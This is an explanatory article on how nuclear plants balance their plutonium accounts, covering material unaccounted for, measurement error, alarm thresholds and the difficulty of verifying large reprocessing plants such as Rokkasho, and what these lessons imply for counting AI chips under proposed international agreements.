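# Material unaccounted for at large nuclear plants, and what it implies for counting AI chips

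## How a nuclear plant balances its books

Nuclear material accountancy means keeping records of plutonium and uranium so that outsiders can check whether any has gone into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, made its first field inspection in 1962. By 2024 it was applying safeguards, its term for such checks, in 190 States, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would put the specialised chips that train and run large AI models under a similar regime. These proposals depend on whether a State can account for its AI chips accurately enough for other States to base an agreement on its figures. Nuclear plants have the longest experience with this kind of accounting, but their record is mixed, and plants that process plutonium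 in bulk never balance their books exactly.

### What a chip account would record

The basic entries would be the chips at each site and every transfer in or out. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would have 120 days to locate and inventory every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and to bring it into declared facilities open to inspection. They would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and could not destroy any without oversight. Without that oversight, a government could explain any shortfall by saying that it had scrapped the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tracking individual chips. Each advanced chip could carry a unique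 ID, and producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry.

AI chips differ a good deal in power, so the number of chips someone owns is a poor measure of what they can do with them. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI, in its public database *AI Chip Sales*, calculates these by dividing the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the same figure for an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Capacity can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

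The unit is a convention based on paper specifications. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter when a model is running. Epoch AI has since built an index that includes them. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Nuclear accountants have a simpler task because they record plutonium in grams and apply one threshold to nearly all grades of it.

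For now, outsiders mostly estimate chip stocks from sales and trade data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the figure has grown since. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides reported revenue by estimated prices. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips shipped by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a figure of 3 million. The result is respectable as an estimate but would be useless as an account, because the gap is about 460,000 chips and nobody could say where any of them were.

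### Striking the balance

Nuclear accounting starts with defining the area to be accounted for. The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a material balance area as a space, inside or outside a plant, where it is possible to determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. A big plant may contain several such areas. The agency relates the size of each to how accurately it can establish the material balance there. A State can also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step. This presumably lets inspectors check what enters and leaves without studying the step itself, and data centre owners would want a similar arrangement.

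At intervals, typically once a year, the operator takes stock of everything inside the boundary. The time between two stocktakings is the material balance period, and at the end of it the operator works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms together give the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is the amount the operator measures. "Receipts" and "shipments" are shorthand for all recorded increases and decreases. The decreases include waste that the operator has measured and discarded, and plutonium-241 that has decayed (its half-life is about 14 years). Even a known theft is recorded as a loss. MUF is therefore only the difference that no entry explains, so a plant can lose a lot of material and still have a MUF of zero if someone measured and recorded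 the loss.

Suppose an area holds 40.0 kg of plutonium at the start of the first period. Nothing goes missing in either period, and every measurement of material entering or leaving is exact, but at the first stocktaking an instrument reads 0.6 kg low.

| Plutonium, kg | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| Receipts | 120.0 | 110.0 |
| Shipments | 118.0 | 112.0 |
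| Book inventory | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| MUF | +0.6 | −0.6 |

In the first period the books show 42.0 kg but the operator measures 41.4 kg, so 0.6 kg seems to be missing. The low reading then becomes the opening stock for the second period. This time the instrument reads correctly, so the operator finds 0.6 kg more than the books show and MUF is negative. The IAEA calls a negative MUF a "gain" of material, although no extra plutonium has appeared. The differences cancel over the two periods, but an operator with only the first period's figures could not have told the bad reading from a theft of 0.6 kg.

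The same subtraction works for chips. Chips that production and transfer records say should be present, minus chips found, gives a chip inventory difference.

### Who measures, who declares, who checks

The plant's operator, the State and the IAEA share the work, a division that goes back to the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for agreements with States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The operator weighs, samples and analyses the material that arrives, leaves and remains, keeps the records and closes the balance. The State runs a national accounting system, sends the declarations to the IAEA and arranges access for inspectors. To verify the accounts, IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with the State's reports. They also come at or just after the stocktaking to check the operator's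 list of items against what is there, and they measure some of the items themselves. They test the operator's instruments too, for instance by giving the plant's laboratory a reference sample of known content and checking its result.

The State that keeps the accounts is also the party the agreement is meant to guard against. As a compromise, the 1972 template requires the IAEA to make full use of the State's system and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily, but also to include independent measurements in its verification. In practice, inspectors still rely partly on the operator's data. When they calculate their own version of MUF, they measure a random sample and extrapolate, and they use the operator's number for any group of items they have not measured. They are also allowed to request only the minimum information they need, and a State can insist that they examine sensitive design documents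 on its own premises.

The template describes accountancy as a measure "of fundamental importance", complemented by seals and cameras. The IAEA undertakes only to state, for each material balance area, how much material was unaccounted for over a given period and the limits of accuracy of that amount. The agreements never required a MUF of zero, so a chip agreement that treated every unexplained difference as a violation would be stricter than the nuclear ones.

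Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, the parties would monitor one another's chips, with a central body to coordinate them, and foreign monitors could accompany domestic officials during transfers and inspections. Rival governments may trust their own people more than an agency's, but they may also be quicker than an agency to mistake a clerical error for cheating.

Separate balances for each area don't cover material moving between them. To check these transfers, inspectors use the shipper-receiver difference, which is the quantity the sender states for a batch minus the quantity the receiver measures on arrival. In the IAEA's own example, the sender's figure for a drum of uranium oxide is 100 kg, the receiver measures 95 kg, and the difference is 5 kg. Without this comparison the loss could go unnoticed, because the sender's balance closes with 100 kg recorded as shipped,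 and the receiver's closes once it has adjusted its books to the 95 kg it measured. The IAEA therefore also matches shipments against receipts, both within and across borders, and twice a year sends States a statement of what it found. A chip registry would likewise need reports from both sellers and buyers, because sellers' reports alone would not reveal a loss in transit.

### How much, and how soon

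Inspectors cannot track every gram, so the IAEA uses a threshold called a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of someone making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in processing and manufacture and is not the same as a critical mass. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

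Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and that the agency accepted them as such. Cochran thinks the threshold for weapon-usable material is far too high and would cut it by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg for plutonium. He cites estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a highly capable designer would need 1 kg for a small explosion of one kiloton, while a designer of low capability who wanted 20 kilotons would need 6 kg. The disagreement is thus partly about which bomb-maker and which bomb the inspectors should have in mind, and measurement can't settle that. The choice matters a great deal in practice, because an accounting system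 that can just about detect the loss of 8 kg is unlikely to detect the loss of 1 kg.

The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt when a State removes a significant quantity (here 8 kg) in a single action, or a smaller amount if that is a large fraction of the declared stock. A diversion is protracted when small removals add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period. The agency's inspection goal for a plant has a component for quantity and one for timeliness. For quantity, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted 8 kg or more over the balance period, and that nobody has secretly produced or separated weapon-usable material at the plant. For timeliness, they must make enough periodic checks to conclude that there has been no abrupt diversion of 8 kg or more during the calendar year. Closing the balance can reveal slow removals but comes too late for fast ones,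 so inspectors also verify the stock between the annual stocktakings.

How often inspectors need to come depends on how fast a thief could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA calls this the conversion time. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, and one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds such as oxide and nitrate or for unused fuel that contains plutonium. The estimate is one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume a State that has prepared its workshops, rehearsed with dummy materials and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

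Older papers give different limits. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set fixed goals for detecting abrupt diversion: one month for unirradiated plutonium, three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The 2022 edition drops that list from its chapter on safeguards concepts, and the agency now sets the frequency and intensity of its checks in a separate approach for each State. Cochran, writing about the old goals, found the one-month goal puzzling. He accepted the estimate that metal could be made into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, partly because Los Alamos had needed nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. A monthly check could therefore arrive after the parts were finished. He also thought that even a month was too short for diplomats to stop anything, which is a harder problem because more frequent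 counting can't fix it.

These rules depend on two kinds of accounting. Item accounting means counting and identifying separate objects that stay intact, such as fuel assemblies. Bulk accounting means measuring material that flows, mixes and divides, such as the solutions and powders in a reprocessing plant like Rokkasho in Japan. In an area that holds only items, MUF should be exactly zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a sign of a problem to investigate, perhaps a bookkeeping mistake. In a bulk area, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF, and the operator, the State and the inspectors must each judge it against sigma-MUF, the standard error that measurement error alone would produce.

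## The standard error of the difference

A MUF of 5 kg might be worrying at one plant and ordinary at another, because sigma-MUF differs from plant to plant.

### Adding the errors

Each of the four terms in the balance is a measured amount, so each consists of the true amount plus an error. The subtraction that produces MUF therefore also combines the errors:

error in MUF = error in opening stock + error in receipts − error in shipments − error in closing stock

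Nobody knows what these errors were in a particular year, but past measurements show how widely each tends to scatter. Statisticians describe the scatter by the variance, which is the average squared error when the errors average zero. The standard error is its square root. If the four errors are independent, a high reading in one term does not make a high reading in another more likely, and the variances simply add. They add even for the terms with a minus sign, because squaring removes it:

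σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)

Suppose the plant in the earlier table also measures its transfers imperfectly, and the standard error is 0.3 kg for each stocktaking, 0.8 kg for the receipts and 0.6 kg for the shipments. The squares of the four errors add up to 1.18, so sigma-MUF is about 1.1 kg. This is well below the 2.0 kg from adding the errors directly, because some of them will usually cancel. Most of sigma-MUF comes from the transfers, and even perfect stocktaking would only reduce it to 1.0 kg. The apparent shortfall of 0.6 kg in that example would have been unremarkable, since it is smaller than sigma-MUF.

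The simple sum is wrong when the same measurement enters the balance twice. If a container arrives during the period and is still in the store at the end, its recorded weight appears in both the receipts and the closing stock, and any error in it cancels out. In a statistical manual for inspectors, the IAEA (1982) lists overlooking this cancellation among the common mistakes in calculating sigma-MUF.

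### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

A year's receipts are the sum of many batches, and the error in that sum depends on whether the batch errors are random or systematic. The IAEA manual illustrates the difference with six uranium pellets sent for analysis. Each result has its own random error, which may be high for one pellet and low for the next. If the analytical method has a systematic error, all six results are off by the same amount, for example too high. Some errors fall between the two. If three pellets go to one laboratory and three to another, each laboratory's bias affects only its own three results. The IAEA calls this a short-term systematic error, but for anyone with results from only one of the laboratories, it is systematic.

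Suppose that an amount T of plutonium enters a plant in a year, in m equal batches. Let r be the relative random standard error of one batch measurement and s the relative systematic standard error. The measured amount in batch number i is then

(T/m) × (1 + S + Rᵢ)

where S is the systematic error, the same for every batch that year, and Rᵢ is the random error of that batch. The m batches add up to

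T + TS + (T/m) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)

The variance of TS is (sT)². The random errors are independent, so their sum has a variance of mr², and multiplying this by (T/m)² gives (rT)²/m. For the whole flow,

variance = (sT)² + (rT)²/m

Dividing the same throughput into more batches shrinks only the random part. Here is the result for 300 kg of plutonium a year, with s at 0.30% and r at 0.36%:

| Batches a year | Systematic part, kg | Random part, kg | Standard error of the flow, kg |
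|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Going from one batch to ten removes about a third of the error. Adding more batches after that barely reduces it, and no number of batches will bring it below 0.90 kg. The IAEA manual likewise states that "merely making more measurements will not help".

An operator can reduce the bias by measuring a standard of known content, estimating the bias and correcting for it, but the estimate has its own error, so some bias always remains. Recalibrating during the year also helps if the calibrations are independent. With k calibrations, each covering an equal share of the throughput, the systematic variance falls to (sT)²/k. But if the calibrations share something, such as a reference standard, any error in it still affects every batch.

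Estimates of chip stocks from revenue have the same weakness. If the assumed price is 5% too high, the estimated number of chips will be about 5% too low, no matter how many quarters of sales the estimate covers.

### What good measurements achieve

To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, the operator measures the volume of the solution, takes a small sample, has a laboratory analyse its concentration, and multiplies concentration by volume. Each step adds an error. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives these figures for dissolved fuel at the start of reprocessing:

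| Step | Random error, % | Systematic error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Volume, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sampling | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Concentration, undiluted samples | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concentration, diluted samples | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For a product, the relative variances add. A new plant that analyses undiluted samples therefore has a random error of 0.36% per batch and a systematic error of 0.30%, the figures used in the 300 kg example. For an older plant that dilutes its samples, the errors are 0.52% and 0.41%. The systematic sampling error comes from evaporation as air lifts the solution from the tank to the sampling point.

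The target values are measurement errors that a typical plant laboratory should be able to stay within under normal conditions. The IAEA bases them on more than thirty years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material, and outside experts review the results. The values are goals with no legal force, and a plant's errors may be larger. The agency has not yet defined a value for systematic sampling error in purified plutonium solution or plutonium oxide.

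When the agency was preparing the 2010 edition, some of the experts asked why it gave two errors for each method, when laboratories normally report a single total. The agency's evaluators answered that they needed both to calculate the error of a sum. For the new plant above, the total error for one batch is 0.47%. An analyst who treated all of it as random would calculate a standard error of 0.14 kg for 100 batches, but the correct figure is 0.91 kg.

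A long trial in Japan shows how accurately an operator can carry out one of these steps, measuring volume. Hosoma (2010), in *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty*, describes a tank at Tokai that received purified plutonium solution, normally about 55 kg of plutonium at a time. Air bubbled slowly out of tubes dipping into the liquid, and the pressure in the tubes gave the liquid's depth and density. Under the target values of the time, the volume error was taken to be 0.2% systematic and 0.3% random, enough to account for more than half the uncertainty in the balance. Over more than fifteen years, during which 6 tonnes of plutonium passed through the tank, the operators kept the errors below 0.1% systematic and 0.15% random.

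Two of the contributions became apparent only after long use. Solid deposits that sometimes formed at the tips of the tubes added about 0.09% to the random error. The tank also seems to have corroded very slightly, so that it held more liquid at a given depth than its calibration implied. Hosoma estimates this effect at roughly 0.05%, although it was too small to be statistically significant. This error is systematic because it makes every batch look slightly too small until someone recalibrates the tank.

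Hosoma worked for the organisation that ran the plant, but inspectors were present during the trial and shared the calibration results. The bigger limitation is that the trial covered only volume. If the older plant described above halved its volume errors, its systematic error for dissolved fuel would fall only from 0.41% to 0.37%, because the errors from sampling and chemical analysis would not change.

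The IAEA lists an expected standard error of 1% for a complete balance, including product, waste and stock, at plants that reprocess plutonium. It set this figure in the 1970s from operating experience and has never revised it. In its 2022 target values, the IAEA accepts that the old standards describe what operators could do several decades ago, but still considers them usable as outer limits. A well-run modern plant can probably do better than 1%, at least when little of its plutonium is in places that are hard to measure.

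Inspectors also use the old standards to police operators. Under the 1982 manual, they compare the operator's calculated sigma with the standard, which is a percentage of the plant's throughput or inventory, whichever is larger. In one example, a uranium fuel factory with a throughput of 240,000 kg has a standard of 0.3%, or 720 kg, and a calculated sigma of 212 kg, so it passes easily. If the calculated sigma were above the standard, the inspectors would use the standard to test MUF. Without this rule, an operator with poor instruments would face a more lenient test than one with good ones.

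### Setting the alarm

The test assumes that nothing is missing, in which case MUF follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at zero with a standard deviation of sigma-MUF. Inspectors choose a threshold and raise an alarm if MUF is above it. A threshold of 1.645 sigma-MUF gives a false alarm probability of 5%, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. There is no negative threshold, because a theft makes MUF larger. In the IAEA manual's example, a plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel has a sigma-MUF of 3.276 kg of plutonium, so the alarm threshold is 5.389 kg.

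A thief could take 5.389 kg from this plant and still have an even chance of escaping notice. A real loss shifts the whole curve to the right, so that its centre is at the size of the loss. When the loss equals the threshold, half the curve lies above the threshold and half below, which makes the detection probability 50%. To raise it to 95%, the curve has to move further, until only 5% of it remains below the threshold. The curve is symmetrical, so its centre must then be another 1.645 sigma higher up:

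detectable loss = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

For the fuel plant this comes to 10.8 kg, twice the alarm threshold and more than one significant quantity.

Inspectors can choose other probabilities. The IAEA now generally sets the false alarm probability at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of innocent discrepancies it has to investigate. This moves the threshold up to 2.326 sigma and makes real losses harder to detect:

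| True loss | Chance of an alarm, threshold 1.645 sigma | Chance of an alarm, threshold 2.326 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 1 sigma | 26% | 9% |
| 2 sigma | 64% | 37% |
| 3 sigma | 91% | 75% |
| 3.29 sigma | 95% | 83% |
| 3.97 sigma | 99% | 95% |

A State with twenty material balance areas, each striking one balance a year, would have to explain an average of one false alarm a year at the 5% setting, or one every five years at 1%. But for a single balance with a given sigma, inspectors can make false alarms less likely only by accepting a higher chance of missing a diversion. Statistics can inform that choice, but how many honest operators to trouble in order to catch a dishonest one is a political judgement. To make both mistakes less likely, inspectors need smaller measurement errors.

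### A small plant at Karlsruhe

The WAK reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany operated from 1971 to 1990. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that it processed around 30 tonnes of fuel and produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. If its balance met the IAEA's 1% standard for plants of its type, sigma-MUF for a year was 3 kg, though this figure doesn't come from WAK's own record. With a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm threshold would be 4.9 kg, and a loss of 9.9 kg would be detected with 95% probability.

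This is close to one significant quantity, so an annual balance at a plant of this size nearly meets the IAEA's goal. The chance of detecting a loss of exactly 8 kg would be 85%, or 63% if the agency allowed only 1% false alarms. Under the stricter threshold of 1 kg that Cochran proposed, a loss of that size would trigger an alarm only 9% of the time, hardly more often than when nothing was missing.

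These probabilities assume that the calculated sigma is correct. Inspectors have traditionally made the same assumption, but the IAEA manual describes exact agreement with the real value as highly unlikely, because the calculation uses estimated errors and approximate formulas, and people make arithmetic mistakes. If WAK's real sigma had been 4.5 kg when the calculation gave 3 kg, the false alarm probability would have been 14% instead of 5%. Ehinger and Johnson report that at Tokai, a larger plant, the lack of reliable error estimates from the operator was a major problem for the monthly balances.

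One check is to estimate the error in two ways. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, distinguish a bottom-up estimate, which combines a method's known sources of error, from a top-down one, which measures how much results for the same items actually differ. They use the term "dark uncertainty" when results differ more than the bottom-up estimate predicts, and they found signs of it in gamma-ray measurements of drums of uranium oxide. Inspectors often have to use gamma-ray detectors in plants where conditions vary, and on items unlike those used for calibration. A bottom-up estimate alone can therefore make a balance look more precise than it is.

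### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It is easy to slide from "MUF is zero" or "MUF is not statistically significant" to "nobody took anything", but these are different claims.

Material can be missing even when MUF is zero, because the observed MUF is only an estimate of the true one (Han, Shin and Kim, 2013). If someone took 4 kg in a year when the measurement errors added up to 4 kg in the other direction, MUF would be zero. With WAK's sigma of 3 kg, errors at least that large in that direction would occur in about one year in eleven.

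A MUF below the alarm threshold, such as 4 kg at WAK, is not statistically significant. The IAEA manual recommends also calculating a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true MUF, and comparing it with both zero and the amount that inspectors are trying to detect. Two sigma either side of 4 kg gives a range from −2 kg to +10 kg, so that year's balance would be compatible with no loss and also with the loss of a significant quantity, 8 kg. At a plant with a sigma of 10 kg, even a MUF of 16 kg would not be significant. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for a theft in which the thief lets the missing material show up in MUF and relies on a large sigma to hide it.

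A material balance alone cannot show whether anyone took material. Sigma-MUF covers only measurement error, while MUF also includes mistakes and unmeasured material. At WAK, for instance, the operator filtered undissolved fuel particles out of samples before analysis, and Ehinger and Johnson write that the plutonium in these particles contributed to MUF.

An alarm can also be weak evidence of theft, even when the detection probability is 95%. If States diverted 3.29 sigma of material in one balance out of every thousand, a threshold of 1.645 sigma would give inspectors about 50 false alarms for every real one.

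## Why a larger plant is harder to verify

One balance a year nearly meets the IAEA's goal at a plant as small as WAK, but it falls far short at the largest plants. If the standard error of a balance is a fairly constant percentage of the plutonium passing through, it grows in kilograms as the plant grows. The amount that inspectors want to detect stays at 8 kg, because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't depend on the size of the plant. Beyond some size, a theft of 8 kg is therefore too small to distinguish from measurement error.

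Under the IAEA's 1% standard, a plant reaches that size at only 240 kg of plutonium a year. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors need a sigma-MUF of no more than 2.4 kg (8 kg divided by 3.29), which is 1% of 240 kg. WAK, at 300 kg a year, was slightly over the limit. The table compares it with two Japanese plants, assuming that each tonne of spent fuel contains 10 kg of plutonium, as it roughly did at WAK.

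| Plant | Fuel a year, tonnes | Plutonium a year, kg | Sigma-MUF at 1%, kg | Loss detectable with 95% probability, kg | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAK | 30 | 300 | 3 | 10 | 85% |
| Tokai | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 33 | 20% |
| Rokkasho | 800 | 8,000 | 80 | 263 | 6% |

### Rokkasho on paper

Rokkasho, in northern Japan, would be by far the largest reprocessing plant the IAEA has ever had to verify in full. *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards* (Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla, 2012) describes it as a duplicate of UP3, a French plant at La Hague. France and Britain had nuclear weapons when they built their big plants, so the European Union's inspectorate, Euratom, did most of the checking there. Japan has no nuclear weapons and has put all its plants under IAEA safeguards.

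The 80 kg in the table is a projection. The plant has not had a year of full production, so there is no annual balance at 8,000 kg to compare with it. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), nuclear-news' reproduction of a September 2026 Japan Times article, reports that the plant was still unfinished and that its completion date had slipped repeatedly. The plant was already in start-up testing in 2005, and some material has gone through it since. The inspectors' on-site laboratory analysed 256 samples with its main instrument in 2008.

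If Rokkasho did run at full capacity and just met the 1% standard, the alarm threshold would be 132 kg, or more than sixteen significant quantities. The test would raise an alarm in 5% of years when nothing was missing and in 6% of years when someone had taken 8 kg, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from it about a theft of that size. At the 1% false alarm rate that the IAEA now generally prefers, they would detect the theft 1.3% of the time.

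Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, suggests accepting more false alarms. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out that people have accepted much more sensitive airport screening since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he thinks plutonium deserves at least as much caution. He was more guarded nine years later. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them or even switch the system off.

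Inspectors have a real choice of threshold at a small plant, but at Rokkasho all the options are poor. To detect an 8 kg loss half the time, they would have to set the threshold at 8 kg, which would give a false alarm in 46% of years when nothing was taken. To detect it 95% of the time, they would have to accept a false alarm in 94% of such years, which is little better than skipping the test and investigating every year.

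### The goal that grew with the plant

The best-known estimate for Rokkasho comes from a 1990 paper that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington. According to Lyman, Miller assumed a measurement error of 1% and calculated that inspectors could detect a loss with 95% confidence only if it was at least 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Dividing 246 kg by 3.29 gives a sigma of about 75 kg, so Miller must have assumed a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year. A throughput of 8,000 kg would raise the detectable loss to 263 kg. Miller probably assumed slightly less plutonium in each tonne of fuel, which doesn't affect his conclusion.

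The IAEA had been making the same calculation. It called the result, 3.29 times the expected standard error, the plant's "expected accountancy capability", and used it to derive an "accountancy verification goal" for judging whether an operator's balance was acceptable. For a plant the size of Rokkasho, the goal was 250 kg.

James Lovett, who had coordinated research on reprocessing safeguards at the IAEA, criticised this goal in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). He explained that it relied on estimates of measurement accuracy from the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s the agency decided not to update them, on the grounds that a tighter goal would penalise operators for adopting good measurement procedures. That worry had some basis, since an operator who expects better instruments to bring a stricter test has a reason not to buy them. But as a result, the official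 goal for a large plant stayed at about thirty bombs' worth of plutonium even after measurements had improved.

Lovett also noticed that most of the inspectors' procedures were for catching false data, and that they looked for falsifications as small as 8 kg. He saw little reason to search that finely if a balance with no false data could be wrong by much more. He compared the inspectors to bank examiners, who need a financial statement that accounts for the money before they check it for forged entries.

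The agency then stopped using the goal. According to Lyman, it does not appear in the revised inspection criteria of 1991 or in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. Some people saw its removal as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thought it could equally be a way of hiding embarrassing figures. The change did not make any material balance more accurate. The formal aim of detecting 8 kg and the 1% standard both remained, so anyone can still work out the old goal by multiplying.

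A chip agreement could have the same problem. If the parties set the alarm at a fixed percentage of the declared stock, more chips could go missing without setting it off each time a data centre was added, but the number needed for a dangerous training run would not rise.

### Does the error have to grow?

Only the systematic part of the error grows in proportion to throughput. When a plant handles four times as many batches of the same size, the systematic error in the total quadruples, while the random error doubles.

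In the earlier example of 300 kg of plutonium in 100 batches, the systematic part of the error was 0.90 kg and the random part 0.11 kg. At 8,000 kg, in batches of the same size, the systematic part would be 24 kg and the random part less than 0.6 kg. These figures cover only the measurement of plutonium coming in, and measurements of the products, waste and stock have errors too.

The claim that error grows with throughput therefore depends on bias, and it fails if operators can keep the biases in different parts of the flow independent. Suppose Japan replaced Rokkasho with 27 plants the size of WAK, each with its own instruments and a sigma of 3 kg. If all their errors were independent, their combined sigma would be 15.6 kg, about a fifth of Rokkasho's. A thief who took 8 kg from one plant would face an 85% chance of detection.

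A State, however, could take 0.3 kg from each of the 27 plants. Each plant's balance would then have the same 6% chance of raising an alarm as Rokkasho's, and inspectors who added all the balances together would detect the combined loss only 13% of the time. They would also face more than one false alarm a year. So smaller plants protect better against a dishonest employee, who can usually steal from only one of them, than against a government that controls them all. If all the laboratories shared a reference standard, that would also remove part of the benefit of smaller plants.

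Adding up several years of balances does not help much either. If someone took 8 kg from Rokkasho every year for ten years, 80 kg would be missing. If the errors were independent from year to year, the sigma for the decade would be about 250 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss from the ten-year total would be 9%. If the bias were the same every year, the chance would still be 6%.

### Does the threshold have to stay at 8 kg?

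Under the accountancy verification goal, the threshold rises with throughput, and it is hard to find a security argument for that. A percentage of throughput is a sensible measure of how carefully an operator accounts for material, but the number of weapons someone could make from the missing material depends on how much is missing, whatever the size of the plant.

The balance has a better chance of detecting a larger loss, and a government that wanted an arsenal would need many times 8 kg. But at Rokkasho, even a government that took 80 kg in one year, enough for ten bombs, would trigger the alarm only 26% of the time. A single bomb may matter less to a State than to a terrorist group, but for a State with no nuclear weapons, the first bomb changes more than later ones.

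Lyman is more worried about terrorists, who might want only one or two weapons and would not care about diplomatic pressure. The IAEA has no formal authority over this threat, which is the responsibility of each State. Lyman argues that the two problems overlap in practice, because a national accounting system good enough for the IAEA to detect diversion by the operator would also help the operator detect theft by staff.

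If anything, the critics would lower the threshold. Lovett thought an efficient design might need only 2 to 3 kg, although he also said that the mixture of isotopes in civil plutonium makes it harder to use than the official calculation assumes. A lower threshold would make Rokkasho's problem worse, so the argument does not depend on the exact 8 kg figure.

### How good could the measurements be?

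The 1% error is the weakest part of the argument, since a modern plant should measure more accurately. The agency never revised the figure to reflect improvements such as the more accurate volume measurements at Tokai. The unchanged standard is therefore poor evidence that measurements have hardly improved since 1990, although Lyman and later Kuperman and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

Lovett looked at the error that specialists expected at a large plant. In 1986 Marsh and Foulkes told an IAEA symposium that 0.1% should be attainable, but they later revised this to 0.2%. Others suggested 0.4%. Lovett chose 0.3% as "probably as good a guess as is currently available" and calculated that the accountancy verification goal would fall from 250 kg to 75 kg, which is the loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability. The standard error would be about 24 kg.

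At a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, with 5% false alarms, the different estimates work out as follows:

| Standard error, % of throughput | Sigma-MUF, kg | Loss detectable with 95% probability, kg | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 263 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 32 | 105 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 79 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 53 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 26 | 26% |
| 0.03 | 2.4 | 8 | 95% |

Lovett's estimate changes the third column a lot but the last column very little. An operator who cut the error from 1% to 0.3% would reduce the amount a thief could hide by some 180 kg, a worthwhile gain. But the chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity would rise only from 6% to 9%. Even with the figure that Marsh and Foulkes abandoned as too optimistic, the chance would be about one in four.

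Better instruments for chemical analysis can only partly close the remaining gap. These plants routinely measure plutonium by passing X-rays through a sample, which is quick but not especially accurate. Cipiti and colleagues report that European laboratories measured plutonium in dissolved fuel with an error of about 0.6%, and that the IAEA's 2010 target values allowed a systematic error of 0.5%. On 8,000 kg, a 0.5% error would be 40 kg.

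Mass spectrometry, which sorts atoms by weight, can bring the error below 0.1%. It is so laborious that the European plants used it and similar techniques for only about a tenth of their samples, mainly to check the X-ray results and calibrate the X-ray instruments. At Rokkasho, inspectors could have an X-ray result within a day but might wait ten working days for the more accurate one from mass spectrometry.

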